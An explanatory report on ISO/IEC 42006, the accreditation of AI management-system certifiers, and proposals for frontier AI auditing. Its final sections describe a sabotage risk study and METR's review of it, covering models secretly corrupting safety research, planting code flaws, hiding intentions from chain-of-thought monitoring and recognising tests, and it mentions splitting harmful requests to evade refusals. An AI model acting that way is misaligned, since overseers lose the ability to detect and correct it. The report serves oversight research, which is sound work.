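# ISO/IEC 42006 and the accreditation of bodies that certify AI management systems

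## How a certificate for an AI management system comes about

ISO/IEC 42006 is an international standard containing rules for the outside organisations that audit and certify how companies manage artificial intelligence (AI). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in July 2025. It accompanies ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which specifies requirements for an AI management system (AIMS), meaning the policies, roles, risk processes and records by which an organisation governs the AI it builds, provides or uses. A company that wants to show that it meets ISO/IEC 42001 can ask one of these outside auditors for a certificate. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of AI governance standards, notes that certification is voluntary.

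### The chain of trust

Customers can rarely check for themselves whether a supplier handles AI carefully, but they can use certification as a substitute. The supplier runs an AI management system, and a certification body, usually also a company, audits the system and issues the certificate. An accreditation body assesses the certification body and attests to its competence. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) does this in Britain, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) does it in the United States. Accreditation bodies in different countries also evaluate one another under an international arrangement that lets a buyer in one country rely on an accreditation from another.

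| Organisation | What it does | Rules it works under |
|---|---|---|
| Client company | Runs an AI management system | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Certification body | Audits the client and issues the certificate | ISO/IEC 17021-1 with ISO/IEC 42006 |
| Accreditation body | Assesses the certification body | ISO/IEC 17011 |
| International arrangement | Makes accreditations mutually recognised | Its members' common rules |

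An accredited certificate is one that a certification body issues within the scope of its accreditation. UKAS sums up the purpose of the international arrangement as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Even so, the British certification body BSI has three accreditations to certify against ISO/IEC 42001. In March 2026 it announced that ANAB had accredited it, in addition to UKAS and the Dutch accreditation body RvA (BSI, 2026). BSI presumably expects some customers to care which national body accredited their certifier.

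Another reason may be that recognition for AI certificates is new. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the recognition arrangement for management systems until 1 January 2026, when a merged body, the Global Accreditation Cooperation, took over. The arrangement has five levels, and IAF's *Annex 1* sets them out as they stood at the end of 2024. The first level holds the standard for accreditation bodies, the second the type of activity, and the third the general standard for certifiers. The fourth holds the standard for certifiers in a particular field, and the fifth the standard for their clients. For information security, these last two were ISO/IEC 27006 and ISO/IEC 27001. The 2024 list had no entry for AI, but the Asia-Pacific accreditation group's list of September 2025, APAC (2025), has ISO/IEC 42006 on the fourth level and ISO/IEC 42001 on the fifth. The levels affect what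 recognition means. In IAF's terms, certificates are "equally reliable" if the certifiers share a general standard, and "equivalent" if the clients share a standard.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

A management-system standard describes how an organisation should run some part of its affairs. ISO 9001 does this for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same template, including the clause numbers and core definitions. Under these standards, an organisation sets objectives and processes, carries them out, checks the results and corrects what went wrong, a cycle known as Plan-Do-Check-Act. According to ISO (2023), ISO/IEC 42001 offers a way to manage AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". Similarly, a factory that makes mediocre products can hold an ISO 9001 certificate if it controls its production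 as the standard requires.

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) reproduces the opening ones in full. The organisation first decides which of its activities the management system covers and what role it has in relation to each AI system, such as developer, provider or customer. Top management then adopts an AI policy, provides resources, and assigns responsibility for keeping the management system in line with the standard and for reporting on how it performs.

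Clause 6, on planning, matters most for judging risk. The organisation writes down its criteria for separating acceptable AI risks from unacceptable ones. It then carries out a risk assessment, in which it identifies risks, analyses what they could do to the organisation itself, to individuals and to societies, estimates their likelihood where it can, and compares the result with the criteria. The next step is risk treatment. The organisation chooses controls, which are any measures that maintain or change a risk, and compares them with the reference list in Annex A to check that it has not missed any necessary ones. It lists the controls it applies or excludes, with reasons, in a statement of applicability. In a separate AI system impact assessment, it examines what a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies.

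Annex A contains 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*. *LAAF* (2026) summarises them as covering policy, roles, impact assessment, the AI life cycle, data, transparency and relations with third parties. The list is a reference, so an organisation can exclude a control if it can justify the exclusion, and it can add its own.

The remaining clauses cover resources, staff competence and documents (clause 7); daily operation (clause 8); monitoring, internal audit and management review (clause 9); and improvement (clause 10). In an internal audit, the organisation audits itself or has someone do so on its behalf. When the organisation finds that it has failed to meet a requirement, it has to deal with the failure and remove the cause.

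These requirements all concern process, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how dangerous an AI system may be. The organisation writes its own risk criteria, and its own designated management approves the treatment plan and accepts whatever risk remains. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) avoids the term "treatment" because, in ISO's general vocabulary, treating a risk can mean transferring or accepting it, and neither reduces the harm.

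Suppose two developers worry about models that could help someone make a biological weapon. One decides that any meaningful help to a novice is unacceptable. The other objects only to help that would impress an expert. Both document their criteria, assess their models against them and obtain the signatures. The planning clauses don't rule out either threshold. However, the AI policy has to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, which would cover any legal limit on dangerous systems. The risk assessment also has to consider consequences for societies, so a developer can't treat mass harm as outside its scope. Whether an auditor would notice a badly chosen threshold depends on what the auditor knows and is willing to challenge.

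### How ISO/IEC 42006 fits on top of ISO/IEC 17021-1

ISO/IEC 17021-1, whose current edition dates from 2015, applies to bodies that certify management systems of any kind. It covers their legal status, impartiality, staff, handling of information, audits, decisions and complaints. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, and a certifier cannot use this newer standard alone.

The National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB), the Indian accreditation body, gives certifiers who apply to it a form that shows this layering clearly. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* prints the clauses of ISO/IEC 17021-1 in order, with the additions from ISO/IEC 42006 inserted in red. On staffing, for example, ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certifier to have access to enough auditors and technical experts for its work. The red text adds requirements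 for each AIMS auditor, including at least one year of work related to AI systems. The rules for on-site audits, certification decisions and appeals have no red text, and are the same ones a certifier would follow for a client's quality system.

Subcommittee 42 of the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42) wrote ISO/IEC 42001 and later ISO/IEC 42006. Once the committee agrees on a draft, ISO's members, which are national standards bodies, vote on it, and at least 75% of those voting must approve. A final draft then goes through a confirming vote with the same threshold (ISO, 2025). The draft of ISO/IEC 42006 won approval to go forward as a final draft in October 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC DIS 42006*. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025) lists the vote on the final draft as running from 19 February to 16 April 2025. The standard was published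 that July.

ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, thus appeared 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for their clients. *LAAF* dates the start of accredited certification to 2024 and 2025, so some certifiers were auditing AI management systems before the AI-specific rules for those audits were final. It describes the evidence on adoption as still thin. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links the standard's detailed competence criteria to the newness of the market. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* now lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the documents that apply to certifiers in its AIMS programme.

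### One company through the three-year cycle

Halden Recruit is an invented company with 150 employees and a product that ranks job applicants for large employers. Some of its customers have started asking for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The steps below follow the requirements that NABCB reproduces, but the dates and findings are made up.

In January 2027 Halden applies to a certification body. It describes the scope it wants (the ranking product and the team behind it), its sites, its staff, its legal obligations and the processes it outsources. It must also disclose whether a consultant helped build the management system and, if so, who. The certification body checks whether it has the competence and time to do the audit, and can decline the application, giving reasons. If it accepts, it works out which skills the audit team needs and draws up an audit programme for the whole cycle. For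 an AIMS, the programme must identify the client's role or roles, which in Halden's case are producer and provider of AI.

Stage 1 takes place in March and covers documents and readiness. The auditors study the design of the management system: the AI policy, the risk assessment, the statement of applicability and the objectives. They need to understand how these fit together at this company so that they can plan the rest of the audit. At Halden they find a procedure for internal audits but no sign that anyone has carried one out. The written report on stage 1 must warn the client of any concern that could later count as a failure, so it includes this finding. The certification body reviews the report before deciding whether to continue, and a poor result can postpone or cancel stage 2.

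In Stage 2, in May, the auditors check whether Halden does what its own policies and procedures prescribe. They interview staff, watch people at work and read records. They work from samples. For example, they may pull twenty impact assessments and find that one lacks an approval. At the closing meeting, they must tell the client that sampling introduces uncertainty. An assessor from the accreditation body may also attend the audit to observe the auditors.

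The audit team records each failure as a nonconformity, a finding that a specific requirement is not met, together with the evidence. The team may not suggest the cause or the remedy, because an auditor who designed the fix would later be auditing their own advice. Halden has to work out both itself. The team also grades each nonconformity as major or minor. A major nonconformity is serious enough to endanger an existing certificate, and it blocks a new one until the certification body has reviewed, accepted and verified the correction. For a minor nonconformity, the certification body only has to review and accept the client's plan to correct it.

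At Halden, the missing approval would probably count as minor and the missing internal audits as major, because without them the company has no working check on itself. Halden promises to tighten its approval procedure, and it also has to carry out an internal audit and show the results. If the certification body cannot verify the audit correction within six months of the last day of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2 before it can recommend certification.

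Halden manages it by the end of June. The audit team hands over its report with a recommendation, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certification decision to be made by people who did not carry out the audit. They check that the information is sufficient for the scope and that the nonconformities have been dealt with, and they grant the certificate in July 2027. The three years run from that decision.

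A surveillance audit follows in each of the next two years, the first within twelve months of the certification decision. These audits are smaller than the initial one and need not cover the whole system. Each time, the auditors look at internal audits, management review, complaints, changes, the client's response to earlier nonconformities, and its use of the certificate in publicity. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier to adapt the surveillance programme to the risks of the client's AI systems and justify the result. The certificate can continue on the audit team leader's positive conclusion, without a new independent decision, unless a major nonconformity or something comparable turns up.

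Between audits, Halden must tell the certification body without delay about anything that may affect the system's ability to meet the standard. ISO/IEC 17021-1 gives as examples changes of ownership, key staff, sites and scope, and major changes to the management system and its processes. The list does not include a new AI model. If Halden replaced its ranking model in the autumn of 2027 under unchanged procedures, the auditors might not learn of it until the 2028 surveillance audit. That delay may be tolerable for software that sorts job applications, but it is harder to accept when a developer's newest model can do dangerous things that the previous one could not.

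The certification body can also audit at short notice, for example after a complaint. It must suspend the certificate if the client seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements or refuses the scheduled audits. If the client does not resolve the problem in the time allowed, the body withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

In the spring of 2030 Halden has a recertification audit, which covers the whole system and its record over the three years. The company must correct any major nonconformity, and the certifier must verify the correction, before the certificate expires in July. If they miss the date, the certificate lapses. If they don't finish the outstanding work within the next six months, Halden needs at least a new stage 2 audit.

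### What a judge of catastrophic-risk governance would have to assess

A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, can go through the same cycle, because ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of any size and type. But the potential harms are far greater for such a company, and the most important part of its management is its catastrophic-risk governance, which covers how it identifies, measures and limits risks of mass harm or loss of control, and who can stop a project. Anyone judging that governance would have to assess at least five things.

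- Capability thresholds and tests. The developer decides which abilities would make a model too dangerous to train further or release without extra protection, and tests for them. A judge has to know whether the thresholds are in sensible places and whether the tests would detect a model that had crossed one.
- Safeguards. These are the measures that keep a dangerous ability out of reach of users, or keep the model itself from acting on it. The question is whether they hold against people who try hard to defeat them.
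- Security of model weights. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Judging their protection means judging it against the attackers who would want them, some of whom may work for governments.
- Internal use of models. A developer's staff and automated systems can use a model months before the public does, or use one that the public never sees. Controls that begin at release miss this period entirely.
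- Authority to stop. Somebody must be able to halt a training run or a launch when the evidence calls for it, at a cost to the company that may be very large. An organisation chart shows who holds the power, and much less about whether that person would use it.

A developer could write all five into its AI management system, and an auditor could then check that the procedures exist and that people follow them. Judging whether the procedures are good enough is harder, partly because the field has not settled what counts as good enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes, in ISO's terms, problems that remain open for frontier AI at each stage of risk management. The auditor of a frontier developer has only a handful of comparable companies and no catastrophe to learn from, whereas an auditor of kettles, or even of recruitment software, can compare a client with many others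 and draw on long experience of what goes wrong.

A certification body would assess such a client under the general rules of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the AI-specific additions of ISO/IEC 42006. Its team would meet the criteria in both standards, and an accreditation body would have attested to all of this. Could that qualify anyone to judge whether the developer has set its limits in the right place and would keep to them?

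## The case for extending accredited certification to catastrophic risk

According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. They must be audited every year to keep them, and with tougher criteria the same audits might also cover catastrophic-risk governance. CEPA cautions that the current certificates show that a company has a process for managing AI risks, but do not guarantee that nobody can misuse Anthropic's model, Claude.

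### Who claims what

Most organisations in the certification business make modest claims about certification. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*, an introduction to the standard from ANAB's parent body, says that "ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify products or services." ISO promises that ISO/IEC 42006 will make audits of AI management systems consistent and credible. When UKAS accredited BSI, UKAS's chief executive, Matt Gantley, spoke of building confidence in the use of AI. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from an industry group, says that the standard deals mainly with organisational practices, whereas EU law targets individual AI systems. All four claim only that certification supports good governance.

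Others would go further. The Standards Council of Canada (SCC), the country's accreditation body, wants extra criteria for higher-risk uses of AI, according to *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* by its communications adviser, Sartoretto. TIC Council (2026), the trade association of testing, inspection and certification companies, proposes new methods such as continuous monitoring and simulations. BSI has warned that the EU's 2026 amendments to its AI law would weaken outside oversight by stopping assessors of some regulated products from reviewing or testing datasets. Outside the industry, the Future of Life Institute (2023), which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, asked EU legislators to require third-party assessment of every provider of general-purpose AI.

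None of the accreditation bodies or certifiers discussed here has proposed a certificate for catastrophic-risk governance. The argument for one combines positions from different organisations, each of which holds only some of them.

### The argument, step by step

The case for extension starts from institutions that already exist and that other countries recognise. A frontier developer sells almost everywhere and will not want to open its most sensitive records to a different inspector in each country. Accreditation allows one audit to be accepted in many countries and provides a check on the auditor. Jose Costa of the Canadian certifier MHM Advisory, quoted by Sartoretto, warns against cheap certificates from non-accredited firms because nobody independent has checked the firm's competence or impartiality. Costa's own firm sells accredited certificates, but his point also applies to AI safety.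 Private experts who assess a developer at its invitation may be excellent, but outsiders have no easy way to tell. Governments have also begun to rely on these institutions. UKAS links its ISO/IEC 42001 programme to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

The same institutions already separate advice from audit. For example, their auditors may not suggest remedies. This separation would be valuable in a field with few experts, where the person best able to judge a test for biological-weapon skills may well have helped a developer design such a test.

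Supporters can also argue that adapting this system would be faster than founding a new profession. A separate corps of frontier AI auditors, such as the proposed one that would grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels, would need its own entry requirements, complaints procedures and international recognition. Accreditation already has all of these, and it can begin before a standard is final. SCC accredited MHM Advisory while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft, then began moving MHM to the final version after publication.

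The last step is to address the generality of ISO/IEC 42001, which leaves each company to write its own risk criteria. Certifiers have solved this problem in other fields with schemes. In ISO's vocabulary, a scheme is a set of rules that identifies what assessors will examine, which requirements it must meet and how they will check. In forestry, for example, a chain-of-custody scheme follows certified wood from the forest through each company that buys and sells it. An auditor can compare how much certified wood a sawmill bought with how much it sold, and find a problem if it sold too much, regardless of its policies. A scheme for frontier developers would likewise need criteria that let auditors check what a company has done, not just its policies.

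### What Canada tried

In 2023, before ISO/IEC 42001 was final, the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) tested part of this argument in a trial with one client, the Alberta financial institution ATB Financial. SCC's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) describes two tracks, one for the company's management system and one for a product.

On the management-system track, ATB first completed the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a Canadian government tool that scores an algorithm on its intended use, its risks and the measures against them. The accounting firm EY, acting as the certification body, then turned the draft standard into specific controls and pieces of evidence and compared them with ATB's practices. When ATB completed the government tool again after EY's assessment, its risk mitigation score had risen. SCC saw a potential link between certification and a better ability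 to find and reduce AI risks.

That is weak evidence for certification itself. The trial covered one company and had no comparison group, and ATB did its own scoring just after EY had shown it where its practices fell short. SCC acknowledges that in a normal audit the certifier would only assess conformity, not help the client achieve it. The trial may therefore have measured the value of EY's advice rather than the effect of certification.

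On the product track, the Responsible AI Institute applied its certification scheme for AI systems to one of ATB's recommender systems. The institute says the software suggests the "Next Best Conversation" for staff to have with a customer. The scheme had about 100 questions on matters such as fairness, robustness and explainability, and applying it to ATB's system led the institute to remove or change around five of them. Roles stayed separate on this track, and the institute could not coach ATB or the firm that did the testing. But the institute had no formal auditor and relied on the knowledge of its own team and advisers.

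EY and ATB both found it hardest to establish that the list of AI models was complete. Models turned up in departments that nobody associated with AI, in vendor software and in open-source tools. The participants also argued over what "organization" and "bias" meant in the draft, and their comments did not make it into ISO/IEC 42001. They could not tell how to grade a company that managed its older AI well and its generative AI less well. EY also found that the professional code for accountants might interfere with ISO audits.

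In response, according to Sartoretto, SCC updated its accreditation requirements, guidance and assessor training, tightened what counts as evidence, and clarified what auditors need to know. The trial had shown the need for inventories of AI systems, records of where data came from, and control over changes and over models rented from other companies. ATB made the impact assessment mandatory.

The most important lesson Sartoretto reports for this case is that ISO/IEC 42001 is general by design, and in higher-risk settings certifiers should pair it with a sector or application scheme that adds testable criteria and sampling rules, as programmes in forestry and food safety do. Auditors would then have less room to interpret the same clause differently, and an accreditation body's assessor observing an audit would have specific requirements to check the auditor against.

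The trial did not test this lesson, though it is plausible. ATB's recommender counted as a low-risk system with little power to act on its own, so the view on higher-risk uses must rest largely on experience with other schemes. SCC also wanted to learn whether the draft was clear enough for audits to be repeatable. Because the trial had only one certifier and one client, SCC could collect EY's opinion but could not see whether a second team would have reached the same findings.

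The method could still be useful. SCC suggests using an existing measure as a benchmark, testing a draft standard on a company and checking whether the measure changes. A frontier scheme could go through the same trial with one or two developers before anyone relied on its certificates, though someone would first have to find a benchmark for catastrophic-risk governance.

### Three routes for a frontier scheme

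ISO and IEC are preparing ISO/IEC 42007, a guide for organisations that want to build conformity assessment schemes for AI. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a draft as open for public comment until 3 November 2026 (*ISO/IEC DIS 42007*, 2026). The draft comes from a joint group of the AI subcommittee and ISO's committee on conformity assessment. An early version, ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), still contains the drafters' notes to one another. It lists the kinds of assessment a scheme can use and the standard assessors follow for each. Three of these kinds of assessment could suit a frontier developer. The criteria below are invented to illustrate each one.

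A sector scheme could add criteria to ISO/IEC 42001 that every frontier developer has to meet. The certification body would still audit the management system under ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006. Authority to stop a project is a good candidate for an added criterion. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns this duty into a detailed checklist. A scheme could build on it by requiring that, for every model release in the past year, the named risk owner received the results of the dangerous-capability tests before the launch decision and had written authority to refuse the launch. An auditor could find a nonconformity with this criterion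 without knowing virology. The sampling rule could be to check every release, since a developer makes few of them.

ISO/IEC 17065 is the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. A certificate under it would cover a particular version of a model together with its safeguards, and the certifier would need test results as well as records. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a European technical report, considers how ISO/IEC 17065 could apply to high-risk AI, and ISO notes that ISO/IEC 42006 can form part of such a scheme. A criterion might be that an independent team spends 500 hours attacking the safeguards and obtains no complete answer to any question on a secret list about biological weapons. That is testable, but somebody has to justify the 500 hours and the list. Updates are also difficult to handle, because a frontier model may change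 many times during the life of a certificate. One of the 2024 draft's authors wrote "Not sure how to tackle this" about what should happen when a developer patches a certified system.

**Verification of a claim under ISO/IEC 17029.** The assessor examines a statement by the company. Verification checks whether a claim about the past is true, and validation checks whether a claim about a future use is plausible. A developer might claim that between January and June no employee or automated agent used a new model internally before the company had finished the tests in its own safety policy. The verifier would compare access logs with test dates. It would also have to look for models missing from the logs, a problem EY and ATB had at a bank. This route is narrow and requires the least judgement from the assessor. It may also be the hardest to get recognised in other countries. The draft points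 to recognition arrangements for the general standards that apply to certifiers of management systems and products, but for claims it points to an arrangement for ISO 14065, which covers bodies that check environmental statements such as emissions reports.

The 2024 draft uses "joint certification" to mean a scheme that certifies both an AI system and the management system behind it, and some commenters thought this was the strongest basis for trust. The combination is appealing for a frontier developer because testing a model does not show who can overrule the testers, and an audit of the organisation may not show that the safeguards are easy to break.

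### How EU law leans on a standard

A voluntary certification scheme applies only to companies that choose to join. Certification would matter more if the law relied on it, and the EU's AI Act shows one way for law to rely on a standard. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or law enforcement, to run a quality management system, but the Act leaves much of the detail to standards bodies. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission requests a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Providers that conform to the standard are then presumed to comply with the corresponding legal obligations (European Parliament briefing, *AI Act*, 2025, with updates to October 2026).

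EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard to reach this stage. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer way to show compliance with Article 17. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation.

ISO/IEC 42001 was already available, so why write another standard? Three BSI specialists, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286*, compare the two.

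| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the assessor | Does the organisation govern AI responsibly? | Does the provider keep each AI system in line with the AI Act throughout its life? |
| Design and testing | Requirements for processes, with controls the company can select | Requirements for each AI system |
| After release | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Monitoring of the systems on the market |
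| Serious incidents | Nothing that matches the Act's reporting duty | Reporting as the Act requires |

Naderi and colleagues find that the two overlap heavily on leadership, planning, resources and internal review, but differ in what a provider has to show for each AI system. They conclude that a purely organisational standard cannot satisfy Article 17 on its own. Supporters of a frontier scheme can take encouragement from this. When ISO/IEC 42001 was too general for a legal purpose, standards bodies wrote a more specific standard, and a company with a good AI management system can reuse much of that system to meet it.

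EN 18286 would not be enough for catastrophic risk, because it supports the Act's rules on high-risk uses, and general-purpose models come under separate rules. Naderi and colleagues also assessed the standard clause by clause for providers whose systems are not high-risk. They found that about 47% of it remains fully assessable and 37% needs reinterpretation. The other 16%, which includes post-market monitoring, loses its content because it depends on legal duties that these providers do not have. The Commission had not requested any standard for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points developers to the Code of Practice, which cannot give them a presumption of conformity.

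The timetable also counts against the claim that this system can adapt quickly. The Commission asked for the high-risk standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. By October 2026 only the quality-management standard had legal recognition, and the delay was one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. An accreditation body can quickly accredit a certifier against a draft, as SCC did, but the Europeans took more than three years to agree on a standard for quality management, which is a far more settled subject than catastrophic risk.

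### The missing criteria

The main objection is that a scheme needs stated requirements, and nobody has agreed on the most important ones for catastrophic risk. For example, there is no agreed limit on how much help with a biological weapon a model may give a novice, or on what chance of losing control of a model is low enough to accept. According to the notes in the 2024 draft, "conformity assessment will not be possible" if nobody can describe a property in a form that allows for specified requirements.

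Some commenters on the draft objected to relying on management systems at all, because the objectives a company sets itself may fall short of what others would accept. A frontier scheme that held developers only to their own thresholds would be open to the same criticism.

Supporters can reasonably reply that much of catastrophic-risk governance can be checked without an agreed level of acceptable risk. An auditor can establish whether the tests came before the launch, whether the person with authority to stop a project saw the results, and whether the list of internal models is complete. Criteria can also start rough and improve with use, as the Responsible AI Institute's questions did in Canada. The 2024 draft lists governments and regulators among possible scheme owners, so a government could set the risk limits and leave certifiers to check whether developers stay within them.

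The reply is convincing for authority, records and internal use. It is less convincing for safeguards and security, where a scheme can specify a test but the pass mark is partly guesswork. For the thresholds themselves, it only shifts the problem to the scheme's owner.

Who that should be is disputed. The *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* from the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, argues that relying heavily on harmonised standards and companies' own assessments risks shifting regulatory power to private actors, and it calls for independent audits of high-risk AI. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman pressed for more openness about how the EU's AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). These complaints would be more serious if a standards committee were deciding how large a risk of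 mass death is tolerable.

Governments have not been eager to decide whether a developer's risk limits are acceptable. When experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice, mandatory outside assessment before a model's release was arguably the most contentious measure, according to the think tank interface, and industry opposed it. A certification scheme for frontier AI could begin without government involvement, with criteria on authority, records and internal use. Its certificates would have to state plainly that nobody had judged whether the developer's risk limits were acceptable.

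## The case for separate frontier AI auditors

Worried governments and customers most want to know whether a developer's risk limits are acceptable, and they would not learn this from a certificate that left those limits unjudged. Some researchers would rather build a new kind of auditor for frontier developers than adapt the existing kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for this. It has 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim. Several work at METR and Apollo Research, non-profit organisations that test frontier models and could expect to do some of the auditing.

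### What a frontier AI audit is

In frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define it, independent auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". The standards can be laws, industry practice or the developer's own policies. Outside standards matter because a company that promised very little could otherwise pass just by keeping its promises.

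An audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour (including loss of control), theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. This scope extends beyond catastrophic risk.

Current practice falls well short of it. Most outside testers have the same access to a model as paying customers. They rarely get more than a few weeks, they work under confidential contracts, and they need the developer's goodwill to see the next model. The developer can therefore influence what they examine, when, and what they publish.

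Brundage and colleagues use aviation to show what can happen when a company supplies the evidence about its own product. Before two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, the US regulator had let Boeing itself certify 96% of the aircraft's parts. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests in this work, but in internal surveys, 39% of them reported undue pressure from management.

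### How a correct finding can mislead

An auditor can assess everything they examine correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

The auditor may have examined only the developer's safest system. A developer has many models at once, and its public chatbot may be well controlled while staff use an internal version with wider permissions. The system may also change after the test, even if the model doesn't, because engineers loosen a filter or add a new tool. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still help with it when a user splits the task into innocent-looking pieces. Finally, a company that protects its public service well may still protect its model weights poorly.

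Because AI systems change so often, an audit report can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review launches and serious incidents as they happened, and monitor live systems automatically. They would state the conditions each conclusion depended on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions changed. Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review.

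Accredited certification avoids some of these errors because it examines an organisation's management rather than a single model. But the client proposes the scope of the certificate, so a developer could leave its riskiest work out. A developer can also introduce a new model between annual audits, as in the invented example of Halden.

### Four levels of assurance

No audit can check everything, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At each higher level, the auditors see more and rely less on unverified claims.

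An AAL-1 (limited assurance) audit covers one system and takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditors query several versions of the model, can switch off some of its safety filters, and read a limited set of internal documents. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and obvious gaps between the company's stated policies and its documents. They take the company's statements largely at face value, so they would miss a secret training run or a procedure that staff ignore in practice. The paper describes this level as achievable now.

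An AAL-2 audit, which gives moderate assurance, takes months or longer and extends to the company's wider practices. The auditors see some of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, records of how the company uses its computing power, and the decisions behind past releases. They interview staff in several departments, repeat some of the company's own tests, and check that the model they examined is the one in use. They still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. In January 2026 the authors expected this level to become feasible by the middle of the year if there was investment in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets.

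At AAL-3, the high-assurance level, the lead auditor stays in the role for years. The auditors have full access to every model, including its weights, and may examine any system, process or decision. They follow major decisions as the company makes them, while automated monitoring checks for undisclosed training. The assurance depends on the monitoring working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues say AAL-3 is very difficult to achieve today but would be possible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

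AAL-4, very high assurance, is for situations in which the company may be cheating with great skill and ample resources. Several independent teams inspect sites at short notice, test chips for tampering, and use cryptographic records to establish what the hardware has done. The level is intended for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. A completely new method of evasion could still succeed. The paper describes this level as infeasible today and gives late 2027 as a possible date, again if investment came quickly.

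They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An audit at either level would probably not catch a developer that set out to deceive its auditors.

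An ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not fit neatly on this scale. It covers the whole organisation, somewhat as an AAL-2 audit does. But it relies on interviews, observation and records, whereas even an AAL-1 auditor is supposed to test the model.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. The report covers the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models, such as a model secretly corrupting safety research or planting flaws in code for a later model to exploit. It concluded that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible.

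METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR checked that conclusion for two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft, and soon afterwards a critique by its own staff. METR replied with a checklist of assumptions that its judgement would depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one.

One group of assumptions concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic's case relied partly on the model being unable to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. If training had penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, it might have learned to hide them. Anthropic first said that such pressure had been negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised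 parts of its report.

This is good evidence for using specialist auditors. A certification auditor could ask the same question, but would first have to know that the answer mattered. An auditor who checked only that Anthropic had written a risk report and had it reviewed internally would have found nothing wrong.

METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them. The main remaining disagreement was about simpler reasoning, because METR thought the model could have learned to conceal misaligned goals, or to recognise a test, without ever writing this down.

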